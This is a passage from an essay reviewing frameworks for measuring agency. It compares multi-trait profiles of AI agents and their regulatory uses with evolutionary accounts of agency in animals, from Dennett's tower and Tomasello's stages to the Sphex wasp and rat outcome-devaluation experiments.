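A high autonomy score requires capability as well as permission. Allowing ChatGPT-3.5 to drive would not raise it to Waymo's level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scales, one for what an agent can do alone and one for what its organisation allows. All six authors work at ExxonMobil, where they assessed a data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower level of permission. In their scheme, permission depends partly on whether people can undo the agent's mistakes. They consider a coding agent's changes to stored software reversible, but not the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process.

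A profile can therefore change while the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make this point and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. Even goal complexity depends on more than the model, because adding memory lets a system pursue a goal for longer.

### Earlier and later lists

Engineers had scales of automation long before there were language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Lists that divide agency into several traits are more recent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) named four: underspecification (achieving a goal without instructions on how to do it), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It used "goal-directedness" narrowly,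 to mean acting as if designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective. Another early list, in the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), consisted of goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposed five traits, including "temporal coherence", a system's ability to remember and stay consistent over time.

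| Subject | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without people | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Long or complicated goals | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Dealing with the environment | None | Environmental complexity | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
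| Coping without exact instructions | Underspecification | Adaptability | Part of goal complexity | Learning and adaptation |
| Range of tasks | None | Part of goal complexity | Generality | None |
| Consistency over time | None | None | None | Temporal coherence |

All four lists include acting without people and pursuing long or complicated goals. The lists are not independent, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bent built on both of the 2023 lists. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found that many authors took their idea of autonomy from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. It also found temporal coherence only in Bent's list, although other authors discussed memory under different names.

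The lists disagree most about breadth. Shavit and colleagues treat generality as separate from being agentic, but their definition of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve. Their example is a system that can answer questions about both programming and law, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would count towards generality. The lists also differ on factory robots. Chan and colleagues call many of them highly autonomous but without agency, because they affect only the product they are making. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme would give such a robot at least 3 for efficacy just because it handles physical objects.

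*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores each system on seven traits, once while it is working for a user and once while it is idle. Claude Code averaged 2.29 when working and 0.57 when idle, and its idle activity came entirely from schedules that users had set. When working, Siri scored 1.71 and ChatGPT scored 1.57, although ChatGPT was running the far newer GPT-5.5 Pro. Siri did better because Apple has connected it closely to the device, which again shows that such scores reflect the product more than the model inside it. The averages assume that ordinal levels can be added. Presgraves also made all the ratings and developed Airi, the companion system that ranked first.

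*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the traits to set a test for which systems count as agents. A system must have a minimum level of autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality. For example, it must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, and to change things on a computer as well as read them. A high level of one trait cannot make up for a low level of another, so the researchers did not have to weight the traits, but they still had to choose each minimum.

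*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects existing tests for each of Bent's five traits. One test measures navigation efficiency by comparing an agent's route to a target with the shortest route. Such tests could replace some of the judgements in these profiles, but they would not settle how to combine a navigation result with a memory result.

### Whether anyone can measure these traits objectively

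Rajcic and Søgaard would doubt that better tests can make such scores objective, because, as with the mouse and the cheese, the same behaviour fits goals described in more or less detail. Looking inside the system may not solve this, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, but this is not strong evidence that goals are undetectable, because only one method was tested on one kind of network. Arghal and colleagues decoded plans several moves long from a language model's activity while it worked.

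The objection about detail applies fully to goal complexity, because AlphaGo's score depends on how we describe its goal, even though its play stays the same. If its goal is to win, it has one goal and scores 2. If we say that it is trying to hold the corners, keep its groups of stones alive and weigh secure territory against influence, it has several subgoals to balance, which sounds more like 4.

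The objection is much weaker against autonomy and efficacy. An inspector can check whether a person must approve each payment, or whether an agent can delete files, without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Generality also depends mainly on which tasks a system can do, although someone has to choose the tasks. A profile keeps a disputed score for goal complexity separate, whereas in a single total it would affect the whole result.

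The traits that are easiest to check are the least informative about whether a system has goals. The objection would apply more strongly to Ngo's list, because judging consequentialism, scale or coherence requires some idea of which outcomes the system is pursuing.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But they would rather put agents in realistic simulations and observe features such as persistence, sensitivity to norms and intervention in the environment. Recording those features separately would produce another profile.

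### What regulators could do with a profile

The EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST are designed to match safeguards to a system's overall level of risk. A single risk level is simple to apply, but it does not show why a system is risky or what would make it safer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each trait to a different kind of safeguard. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system, while high efficacy calls for safety measures and assessments of possible harm. Systems with complex goals are harder to check because people can't just compare the output with a correct answer. High generality is a reason for rules that apply across industries.

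With generality counted double, Claude and Waymo have the same total, so a regulator who set tiers by that total would put them in the same one. But road-safety rules cover most of what could go wrong with a self-driving car, while a general model with tools might cause problems in medicine, finance and education at the same time.

Profiles also allow rules about combinations of traits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want. A regulator could allow an autonomy of 5 in a sealed simulation, where efficacy is 1, but forbid it in a chemical plant. A limit on the sum of the two scores can't express this rule, because a sum of 6 could mean either full autonomy in the simulation or an autonomy of 3 with an efficacy of 3, and the two might call for quite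 different safeguards.

A profile can also help identify a remedy. Without retraining the model, a company could reduce an agent's autonomy by requiring approval for payments, or its efficacy by withdrawing access to a database. In Zheng and colleagues' proposed procedure, reviewers first assess what an agent can do, then lower its permissions until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, the organisation must redesign the system before using it. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. The certificates would need renewal whenever a developer changed the agent's tools or approval rules.

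Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The first of the framework's four parts is to assess and limit risks in advance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Regulators will often lack the information to do this well. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 leading agents and found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model, for only four.

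## Stages of agency in evolution: Dennett and Tomasello

Some accounts of how agency evolved arrange traits in stages, with each stage adding something to the earlier ones. On these accounts, an animal with a late trait should also have all the earlier ones, whereas a profile allows any combination of traits.

A strict ladder is a much stronger claim than a list. Six independent traits, as with Ngo's list, would allow 64 profiles. A strict ladder allows only 7, from none of the traits to all six, because each trait requires all the earlier ones. If evolution worked like this, a single number, the animal's highest rung, would be enough to describe its profile. The other 57 profiles should never occur, unless a species has lost a trait that its ancestors had. One well-documented animal that has a later trait without an earlier one therefore counts against the ladder.

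### Dennett's tower

Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, also ranked creatures by how they find out what works. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) calls this ranking the Tower of Generate-and-Test, because on every floor one process produces varied candidates and another keeps the good ones. He names the floors after Charles Darwin, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

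| Creature | What varies | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Whole organisms, through mutation and recombination of genes | Survival and reproduction |
| Skinnerian | Actions that the animal tries out | Inborn reinforcers, such as pleasure and pain, that respond to the results |
| Popperian | Possible actions that the animal has not yet performed | An "inner environment" containing information about the outside world |
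| Gregorian | Possible actions, including ones that depend on words and other tools | An inner environment that also contains what other people have discovered |

Suppose a poisonous berry spreads through a forest. Darwinian creatures that like the taste die, and after many generations the survivors' descendants avoid it. A Skinnerian creature eats one berry, feels ill and stops, which works only if the first berry doesn't kill it. A Popperian creature can work out that the berry is probably dangerous and leave it alone, and a Gregorian creature can read a warning sign.

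Before it acts, the Popperian creature needs information that makes it favour actions that would succeed in reality. Dennett points out that this information can't be a complete copy of the world, since an imagined stove would then have to be hot enough to burn an imagined finger. Gregorian creatures improve their information with tools that others have designed. A pair of scissors, for instance, gives its user the benefit of someone else's work on how to cut things. Dennett considers words the most important of these tools. He calls the whole tower "outrageously oversimplified".

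In the same text, Dennett contrasts two ways of controlling behaviour that do not fit easily into a tower. One gives each part of a system only the information it needs for its own job, and the other gives each part as much information about the whole project as possible. A weaverbird and a child who copies it might build identical nests by the same steps, with very different processes in their brains. Dennett also cites beavers, which hate the sound of running water. When a researcher played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett suggests that chance may sometimes decide which kind of control a species evolves, and that major changes are difficult afterwards. If so, the beaver's way of building dams is an alternative to ours, not an earlier stage of it.

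### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives another staged account in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), which distinguishes four kinds of agent among our ancestors. All four are feedback control systems, which perceive a situation, compare it with a goal and act to reduce the difference.

Tomasello is interested in who or what controls a behaviour, not in how complex it is. Tomasello (2024), in *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of the book, observes that spiders' webs and ants' nests are at least as complex as anything a mammal makes, but that inherited biology largely controls their construction. Squirrels also inherit a tendency to hide nuts, but each squirrel has to judge where to hide a particular nut. Tomasello hypothesises that individual control evolves where the environment is too unpredictable for fixed responses to work.

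| Kind of agent | Ancestors and living examples | Control added | Source of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates; lizards | Pursues a goal flexibly and decides whether to act | Prey that moves about unpredictably |
| Intentional | Early mammals; squirrels and rats | An executive tier compares possible actions and monitors them | Competitors within the animal's own social group |
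| Rational | Early great apes; chimpanzees | A reflective tier monitors and evaluates the executive tier's decisions | Stronger competition, in which it helps to know what rivals see and want |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Partners regulate themselves and each other by shared goals and standards | Dependence on partners for food, and later competition between groups |

Tomasello does not count nematodes, which are tiny worms, as agents. Food either enters a nematode's mouth as it moves about or doesn't. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* explains that a lizard has to leave its hiding place, go somewhere with insects and pick one out. Tomasello thinks the lizard considers one opportunity at a time and decides whether to go for it. A mammal can compare two options. Rats at a fork in a maze sometimes stop and look back and forth before they choose, which he takes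 as a sign that they are simulating both options.

Tomasello places flexibility before planning in evolution, but Ngo's definition of flexibility requires a plan that the agent can change. A lizard that turns when an insect moves is flexible in Tomasello's sense whether or not it had a plan.

The evidence for the rational stage includes experiments on what chimpanzees know about each other. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews studies in which Brian Hare and colleagues put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, which contained two pieces of food. The dominant would take any food it could see, but a small barrier hid one piece from it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often. They did so even when they had to choose before the dominant entered, so they were not just reacting to its movements.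 When the barrier was transparent, they chose the two pieces equally often.

Great apes also monitor their own uncertainty, and may look for more information before they choose. Tomasello proposes that this ability evolved together with the ability to understand others. But in 1997 he and Josep Call had concluded that there was no solid evidence that non-human primates understood the mental states of others. His view changed because the experiments improved. Claims that a species lacks a trait are therefore much less secure than claims that it has one. A counterexample to a ladder of traits needs both kinds of claim, because it must show that a species has a higher trait but lacks a lower one.

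Tomasello thinks even chimpanzees rarely pursue shared goals. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* gives his example of a monkey hunt. Several chimpanzees chase the monkey, but after the kill, all the chimpanzees grab what they can, including those that took no part. By contrast, when a task needs two people, children as young as three agree to do it together.

### Which animals can learn in which ways

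In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) examines whether the animal kingdom has the structure of a tower. Evolution produces branching trees, but a tree can still contain a fixed order of traits if one always appears before another. He finds good evidence for such an order at the bottom of Dennett's tower, after adding a floor that Dennett left out.

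The additional floor is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. The animal doesn't have to try anything out, so this kind of learning doesn't fit the generate-and-test pattern. Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can learn this way Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, and places them between the Darwinian and Skinnerian floors. A 2013 review of learning in invertebrates found classical conditioning in almost every major group, including a nematode with 302 neurons. Trial-and-error learning was rarer, and every group listed as capable of it was also capable of classical conditioning. Bees and crabs can do both, but the review listed only classical conditioning for spiders and wasps.

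Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't have trial-and-error learning without classical conditioning, but he suspects this never happens because classical conditioning is so useful and so easy to evolve. Classical conditioning needs only a simple change in the connections between neurons, whereas trial-and-error learning requires a way to register the results of an action and adjust later behaviour.

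He thinks the tower probably splits into four branches above the Skinnerian floor. Animals can learn abstract relations, reason about causes, copy others or make mental maps, with no fixed order among them. Honeybees trained to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to shapes of new sizes. They also make mental maps and learn from each other, but there is no sign that they reason about causes. Red-footed tortoises can imitate, although they have little social life.

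Reasoning about causes is more than noticing patterns. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature can learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. A Skinnerian creature can learn to shake branches, but only after happening to shake one. An animal that understands causes can shake the branch itself after only watching the wind. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested this with a puzzle box that sometimes released food while New Caledonian crows or two-year-old children interacted with it. The children worked out a new way to make the box release its reward, and the crows did not, although they are well known for making tools.

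Godfrey-Smith's picture is looser than a strict ladder but still excludes most combinations of its seven traits. A ladder would allow 8 profiles, and free combination would allow 128. If animals need at least one of the four abilities before they can test possible actions in their heads, his picture allows 33: 1 with no learning, 1 with classical conditioning alone, 16 with both kinds of conditioning but no inner testing, and 15 with inner testing as well.

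Learning from others fits especially poorly into Dennett's tower. It helps to define the top floor, but simple copying is widespread and doesn't seem to require inner testing. A model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers explains why copying can evolve early. Suppose that learning by trial and error brings an animal 10 units of food but uses up 2, for a net gain of 8. A rare copier gets almost 10, because nearly everyone around it has learned what works. As copiers become common, more of them copy each other's outdated behaviour, until they also gain only 8. The two types can then coexist, and the population is no better off than it was without copiers. Dennett can reply that Gregorian creatures use words and designed tools, which tortoises do not. This would preserve the order of his floors but leave much of social learning without a floor of its own.

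Godfrey-Smith also disputes how Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures. Dennett has counted fish and many other animals as Popperian because they use information to filter which new behaviours they try. But classical conditioning can do that, so this standard would include nearly every animal. Godfrey-Smith reserves the term for animals that can work out what would happen if they acted. He is sure only that people can do this, although some mammals and birds might too.

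### Spiders and birds that seem to plan

Dennett's and Tomasello's ladders would not lead us to expect planning in a spider. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* eat other spiders and often reach them by long detours. In *Araneophagic Jumping Spiders Discriminate between Detour Routes That Do and Do Not Lead to Prey*, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson (1997) let *Portia* look from a raised platform at bait and two routes, only one of which led to the bait. To take either route, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the bait. The spiders chose the right route more often than the wrong one, even when they had to walk past the wrong one to get there.

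This meets a modest definition of planning, because the spider compares two routes before taking either, though it may not imagine the journey. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew later found that *Portia* looks along possible routes before setting off, and pays more attention to an unbroken route than to one with a gap. The spider could do this by following a simple rule, in which it looks along a continuous path, turns back at any gap, and then walks towards the path it looked at most.

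*Portia* can plan, and it also uses trial and error when it hunts. It plucks the web of its prey in different patterns and repeats those that get a useful response. Whether this makes it a Skinnerian creature depends on whether it remembers what worked for next time, because Godfrey-Smith requires a lasting change and not just a response to what is happening now. If spiders could not learn by trial and error, *Portia* might be a counterexample to Dennett's tower, because it would have planning without Skinnerian learning. *Portia* is better evidence against the assumption that planning came late and only to animals with large brains than against any particular order of traits.

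Western scrub jays store food and return for it later. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays*, Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) shut jays in one of two rooms each morning for six days, alternating between them. The jays always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts, which they could store in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast, where they might wake up hungry.

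The jays might have planned for breakfast, but they might also have stored food in that room because they associated it with hunger. In a second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other dog food. The jays tended to store each food in the room that didn't have it at breakfast. Hunger can't explain this, because neither room left them hungry. Critics such as the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis replied that jays might tend to spread each kind of food around without imagining the next morning.

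*Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, 2017) tested whether ravens could plan for something they do not do in the wild. Five ravens learned to use a stone to open a box of food. The researchers took the box away, later offered the ravens a choice between the stone and objects that would not open the box, and brought the box back after a delay. The ravens chose the stone about four times in five when the delay was fifteen minutes, and almost nine times in ten when it was seventeen hours. They did about as well with a token that they could exchange for food.

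The simpler explanation is that the stone had become attractive in its own right because it had often led to food, while the other objects had not. Johan Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, built a computer model that learned in this way and had no representation of the future. It reproduced much of the ravens' performance. The ravens' choices alone therefore can't show that they plan, although the model's results don't prove that ravens learn the same way.

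Even if these birds do plan, they don't refute a sequence of stages unless they lack an ability from an earlier stage. They could still cast doubt on how Tomasello groups abilities into stages. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, which builds on his account, lists planning for future goals, causal reasoning and monitoring one's own uncertainty among the abilities of great apes. Jays and ravens may plan for future goals, and New Caledonian crows failed a test of causal reasoning. Because these results come from different species and different tests, they don't show that an animal can have one ability without the other. A single species that could plan for tomorrow but repeatedly failed well-designed tests of causal reasoning would be a stronger challenge.

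### The story of the *Sphex* wasp

The *Sphex* wasp has long been the standard example of an inflexible animal. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there and goes in to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular story she does this every time, in one case forty times in a row, and never pulls the cricket straight in. Ngo's word "sphexish" comes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who based it on this story. Dennett referred to the story repeatedly over thirty years.

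*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, but he reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon began to pull the cricket straight into the burrow. He treated the rigid wasps as the normal case without saying why. Several researchers have since repeated the test, including the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, the ethologists Gerard Baerends and Walter Teschner, and the biologist Jane Brockmann.

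| Researcher | Wasps | What happened when they moved the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, first colony | One wasp still repeated the visit after 40 moves |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, second colony | First wasp pulled the prey straight in after 2 or 3 moves |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Pulled it straight in after 4, 4 and 7 moves on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp changed its behaviour |
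| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 stopped repeating it; 5 gave up looking for the prey; 4 did not finish |

A 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported Fabre's forty repeats and the Peckhams' opposite result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references, but in 1963 he retold only Fabre's result and left out Fabre's name. Philosophers and cognitive scientists then took the story from Wooldridge, and few had any reason to check the research on wasps.

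Some of the repetition also has a practical purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going back in helped keep the prey from getting stuck in the entrance. Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep slope lose its caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt, it gripped the caterpillar by the middle, held it above the hole with its legs while turning round, and pulled it in.

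The Peckhams and Fabre disagreed about whether insect behaviour is fixed, and Keijzer concludes that neither extreme is right. Baerends' wasps, for example, repeated the visit up to twenty times, but they also looked after several nests at once. A wasp learned how much food a larva needed from a single morning inspection of its nest, which influenced how many caterpillars the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. When Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests, the wasps adjusted their deliveries. The same insect can therefore be rigid in one task and flexible in another, so one task is a poor basis for assigning the whole species to a stage.

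### Objections to staged accounts, and the replies

The most common objection is that a ladder resembles the old *scala naturae*, which ranked all living things from lowest to highest. Lizards and squirrels are not our ancestors, and their lineages have been evolving for as long as ours. The anthropologist Alexander Kozintsev (2024), in *Вверх по ступеням агентности*, a Russian review of Tomasello's book, defends the ladder as a description of one path through the evolutionary tree. Other branches split off from the path to humans one after another, and some of their living members have changed relatively little. This defence holds only to the extent that lizards and squirrels control their behaviour as our ancestors did, which we can't learn directly from fossils.

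*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* agrees that agency has different levels, but finds no reason for Tomasello's stages to start with reptiles, because many fish and invertebrates also have sophisticated behaviour. Kozintsev adds that long stretches of evolution separate the stages, and that little is known about control in fish, amphibians or monkeys. More data on these animals could show that the changes were gradual and that the stages are only convenient divisions.

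Tomasello can answer both objections well because his stages describe kinds of control rather than species. He holds that even ants, spiders and bees make some decisions of their own, and that one animal can have more freedom in some activities than in others. He also accepts that some birds independently evolved control similar to that of mammals. On this reading, planning in *Portia* or a raven is consistent with his account, and might even support it if several lineages went through the same stages in the same order.

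However, the reply makes part of the order true by definition. An executive tier monitors and controls the pursuit of goals, so an animal can't have one without pursuing goals. Likewise, a reflective tier monitors the executive tier, so an animal can't have the first without the second. The remaining testable claim is that the abilities within each tier occur together, so that an animal that can compare two actions can also hold back an impulse and notice its own mistakes. An animal with one of these abilities but not the others would count against that claim, whatever its place in the tree of life.

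Dennett gave a different reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who argued in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018) that his reluctance to credit animals with understanding relies on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds there are. She also questioned how small changes could produce the leap from one kind to the next. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett answered that his four creatures are caricatures. They resemble a designer's specifications for a mind, with little detail about how evolution met them, and real animals can fall between them. For example, a rat that gets sick after eating a new food will avoid its taste after that one experience, whereas a simple Skinnerian creature would need many trials. But an experimenter can easily fool the rat, because it relies on the taste and has no real understanding of what made it ill. Dennett sees this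 kind of learning as a simple substitute for a Popperian creature's model of the world.

This reply makes the tower more believable but less informative. If there are animals at every point between two floors, the tower still describes a direction in which minds can improve, but we can no longer infer an animal's whole profile from its highest floor. A single strange animal also couldn't refute the tower, since Dennett could always place that animal between floors.

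### An account without a ladder

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny treats the way animals represent the world and the way they are motivated separately, rather than putting all the changes in one order. The two may have evolved under different pressures. An animal that recognises a predator by only one cue is easy to fool, and other animals gain by hiding or imitating such cues. This favours animals that use several cues to track the same thing. Some animals go further and store information that isn't tied to any particular response. For example, a bird that remembers where a stream is can go there to drink, bathe or look for insects.

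Such a bird might still act on whichever drive is strongest at the moment, such as hunger or fear. Weighing outcomes against each other requires something more like preferences, which Sterelny thinks need their own evolutionary explanation. Three levels of representation and two kinds of motivation give six possible combinations if they vary independently. A ladder with the same steps would allow only four. Depending on which step came first, it would leave out either a bird with a detailed map and simple drives or an animal with a cruder picture of the world and real preferences.

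## Rats, habits and the value of outcomes

A rat that presses a lever for food may simply be repeating an action that has brought food before, as Dennett's Skinnerian creatures do. Or it may press because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants the food. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the food stays attractive and the lever keeps working, so psychologists tell them apart by changing one of these conditions.

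### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out two criteria for goal-directed action in animals. An action meets the belief criterion if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action causes an outcome. It meets the desire criterion if it depends on how much the animal currently values that outcome. The criteria apply to single actions rather than whole animals. Of Ngo's six traits, they come closest to consequentialism, though the plan involved may be only one step long.

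The main alternative to goal-directed action is a habit, in which a stimulus triggers a response regardless of the result. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a light switch. Someone who wants to read turns on the light to see, but a person walking into a dark room may press the switch automatically, and may keep doing so after it has broken.

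Researchers can test for belief by changing what an action causes. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. If one of the foods then starts to arrive whether or not the rats perform the action that used to earn it, goal-directed rats perform that action less.

In a harsher test, the action cancels the food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Eventually the signal no longer predicted food, so the pigeon stopped pecking. This brought the food back, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The pigeon got food only when it didn't peck, and getting that food made it resume pecking. This counts against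 an earlier suggestion by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff that an animal in this position might reasonably go on believing that its action worked, because it still got food some of the time.

### Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiment

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion by making a reward unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this in four steps.

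1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The researchers gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the other food. They did this by pairing the food with illness, which they induced with injections of lithium chloride.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.
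4. Finally, the researchers brought the food back to check that both groups had acquired equally strong aversions.

In the third step, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. The groups differed only in which food had become unpleasant. Both had learned to press for the same food and both had been ill, so neither training nor general sickness explains the difference in pressing. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether they gave the two foods on separate days or alternated them within a session.

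The test had to omit the food because a rat that pressed and tasted an unpleasant pellet could then press less, which would only show that it learns from bad results. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Both groups tend to slow down because pressing no longer brings food, so the comparison with the control group matters.

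The experimental rats did not stop pressing altogether. Dickinson later suggested that the remaining presses were habitual, so goals and habits may both contribute to a rat's behaviour at the same time. In an earlier experiment by Adams, which Nelson describes, devaluing the food had no effect while pressing went unrewarded. The rats with the aversion pressed less than controls only when pressing produced food again.

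### How a rat learns what food is worth

A rat may need to taste a food again before its new value affects lever pressing. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) review experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar solution. After the illness, the rats pressed the lever as much as before unless they had tasted the solution again. Similarly, rats that become thirsty instead of hungry don't change how hard they work for sugar solution until they have drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the outcome.

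Robert Rescorla found that a single bout of illness could make rats respond less for a reward, even if they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this effect depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after the sugar session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the drink.

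During training, the immediate group performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times. The delayed group's rates were almost the same, at 5.5 and 6.5. In a test without reward the next day, the immediate group did the second action less than the delayed group, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the learned value of the drink controls the earlier action, while the final action depends on a simpler process like Pavlov's conditioning. If so, a drop in responding after devaluation is not always evidence of a belief about what the action causes.

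### Overtraining and damage to the prefrontal cortex

Adams also found that extended training can make pressing insensitive to devaluation. One explanation is that a practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer notices a connection between pressing and food. If food comes after every 20 presses on average, a new rat that presses twice a minute one day and ten times a minute the next gets food five times as often on the second day. A practised rat that presses 15 times a minute every day never sees such a difference. Nelson's experiments support this explanation, because habits developed as rats reached stable rates of pressing. When Nelson disrupted these rates by changing the size or frequency of the reward, overtrained rats became sensitive to the reward's value again.

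Overtraining does not always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after long training on several actions with different rewards. The variety may have kept them aware of what each action earned.

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for the balance between goals and habits. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats with damage to an area called the prelimbic cortex did not respond to devaluation. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau compared this area with its neighbour, the infralimbic cortex, in an experiment that *Investigating habits* also discusses. Each rat learned to press two levers in different chambers, earning about 500 rewards of one type from one lever and 50 of another type from the other. The rats then had an hour to eat as much as they wanted of one reward, which temporarily put them off it. They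 were then tested on each lever for 15 minutes without reward.

| Rats | After 50 rewards | After 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10 rats) | Goal-directed | Habitual |
| Prelimbic damage (10 rats) | Habitual | Habitual |
| Infralimbic damage (7 rats) | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

In this double dissociation, the two kinds of damage have opposite effects on a single test, whereas in the one between the memory patients HM and KF, the patients failed different tests. Losing one shared resource can't easily explain opposite effects, because the loss would have to make some rats more sensitive to the value of food than healthy rats are. But the result fits a single balance between two influences, which damage can tip either way.

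*Investigating habits* qualifies the infralimbic result by pointing out that these rats pressed more than healthy rats for the reward they still wanted, but did not press less for the one they had just eaten. Killcross and Coutureau's explanation was that eating for an hour reduces motivation in general, which weakens habits, but a rat acting on its goals will still work for a food it wants. Another experiment gave a clearer result: when researchers injected dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the infralimbic cortex, rats pressed more for the valued reward and less for the devalued one.

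*Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* (Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues, 2009) describes the prelimbic cortex's contribution as temporary, so the region may not be necessary for goal-directed behaviour at every stage. A habit does not have to erase what the rat knew before. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), rats had pressed so often for one food that devaluing it did not change how much they pressed. After a single session in which a different food arrived unexpectedly, devaluing the original food reduced their pressing again.

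### Skill without regard for the outcome

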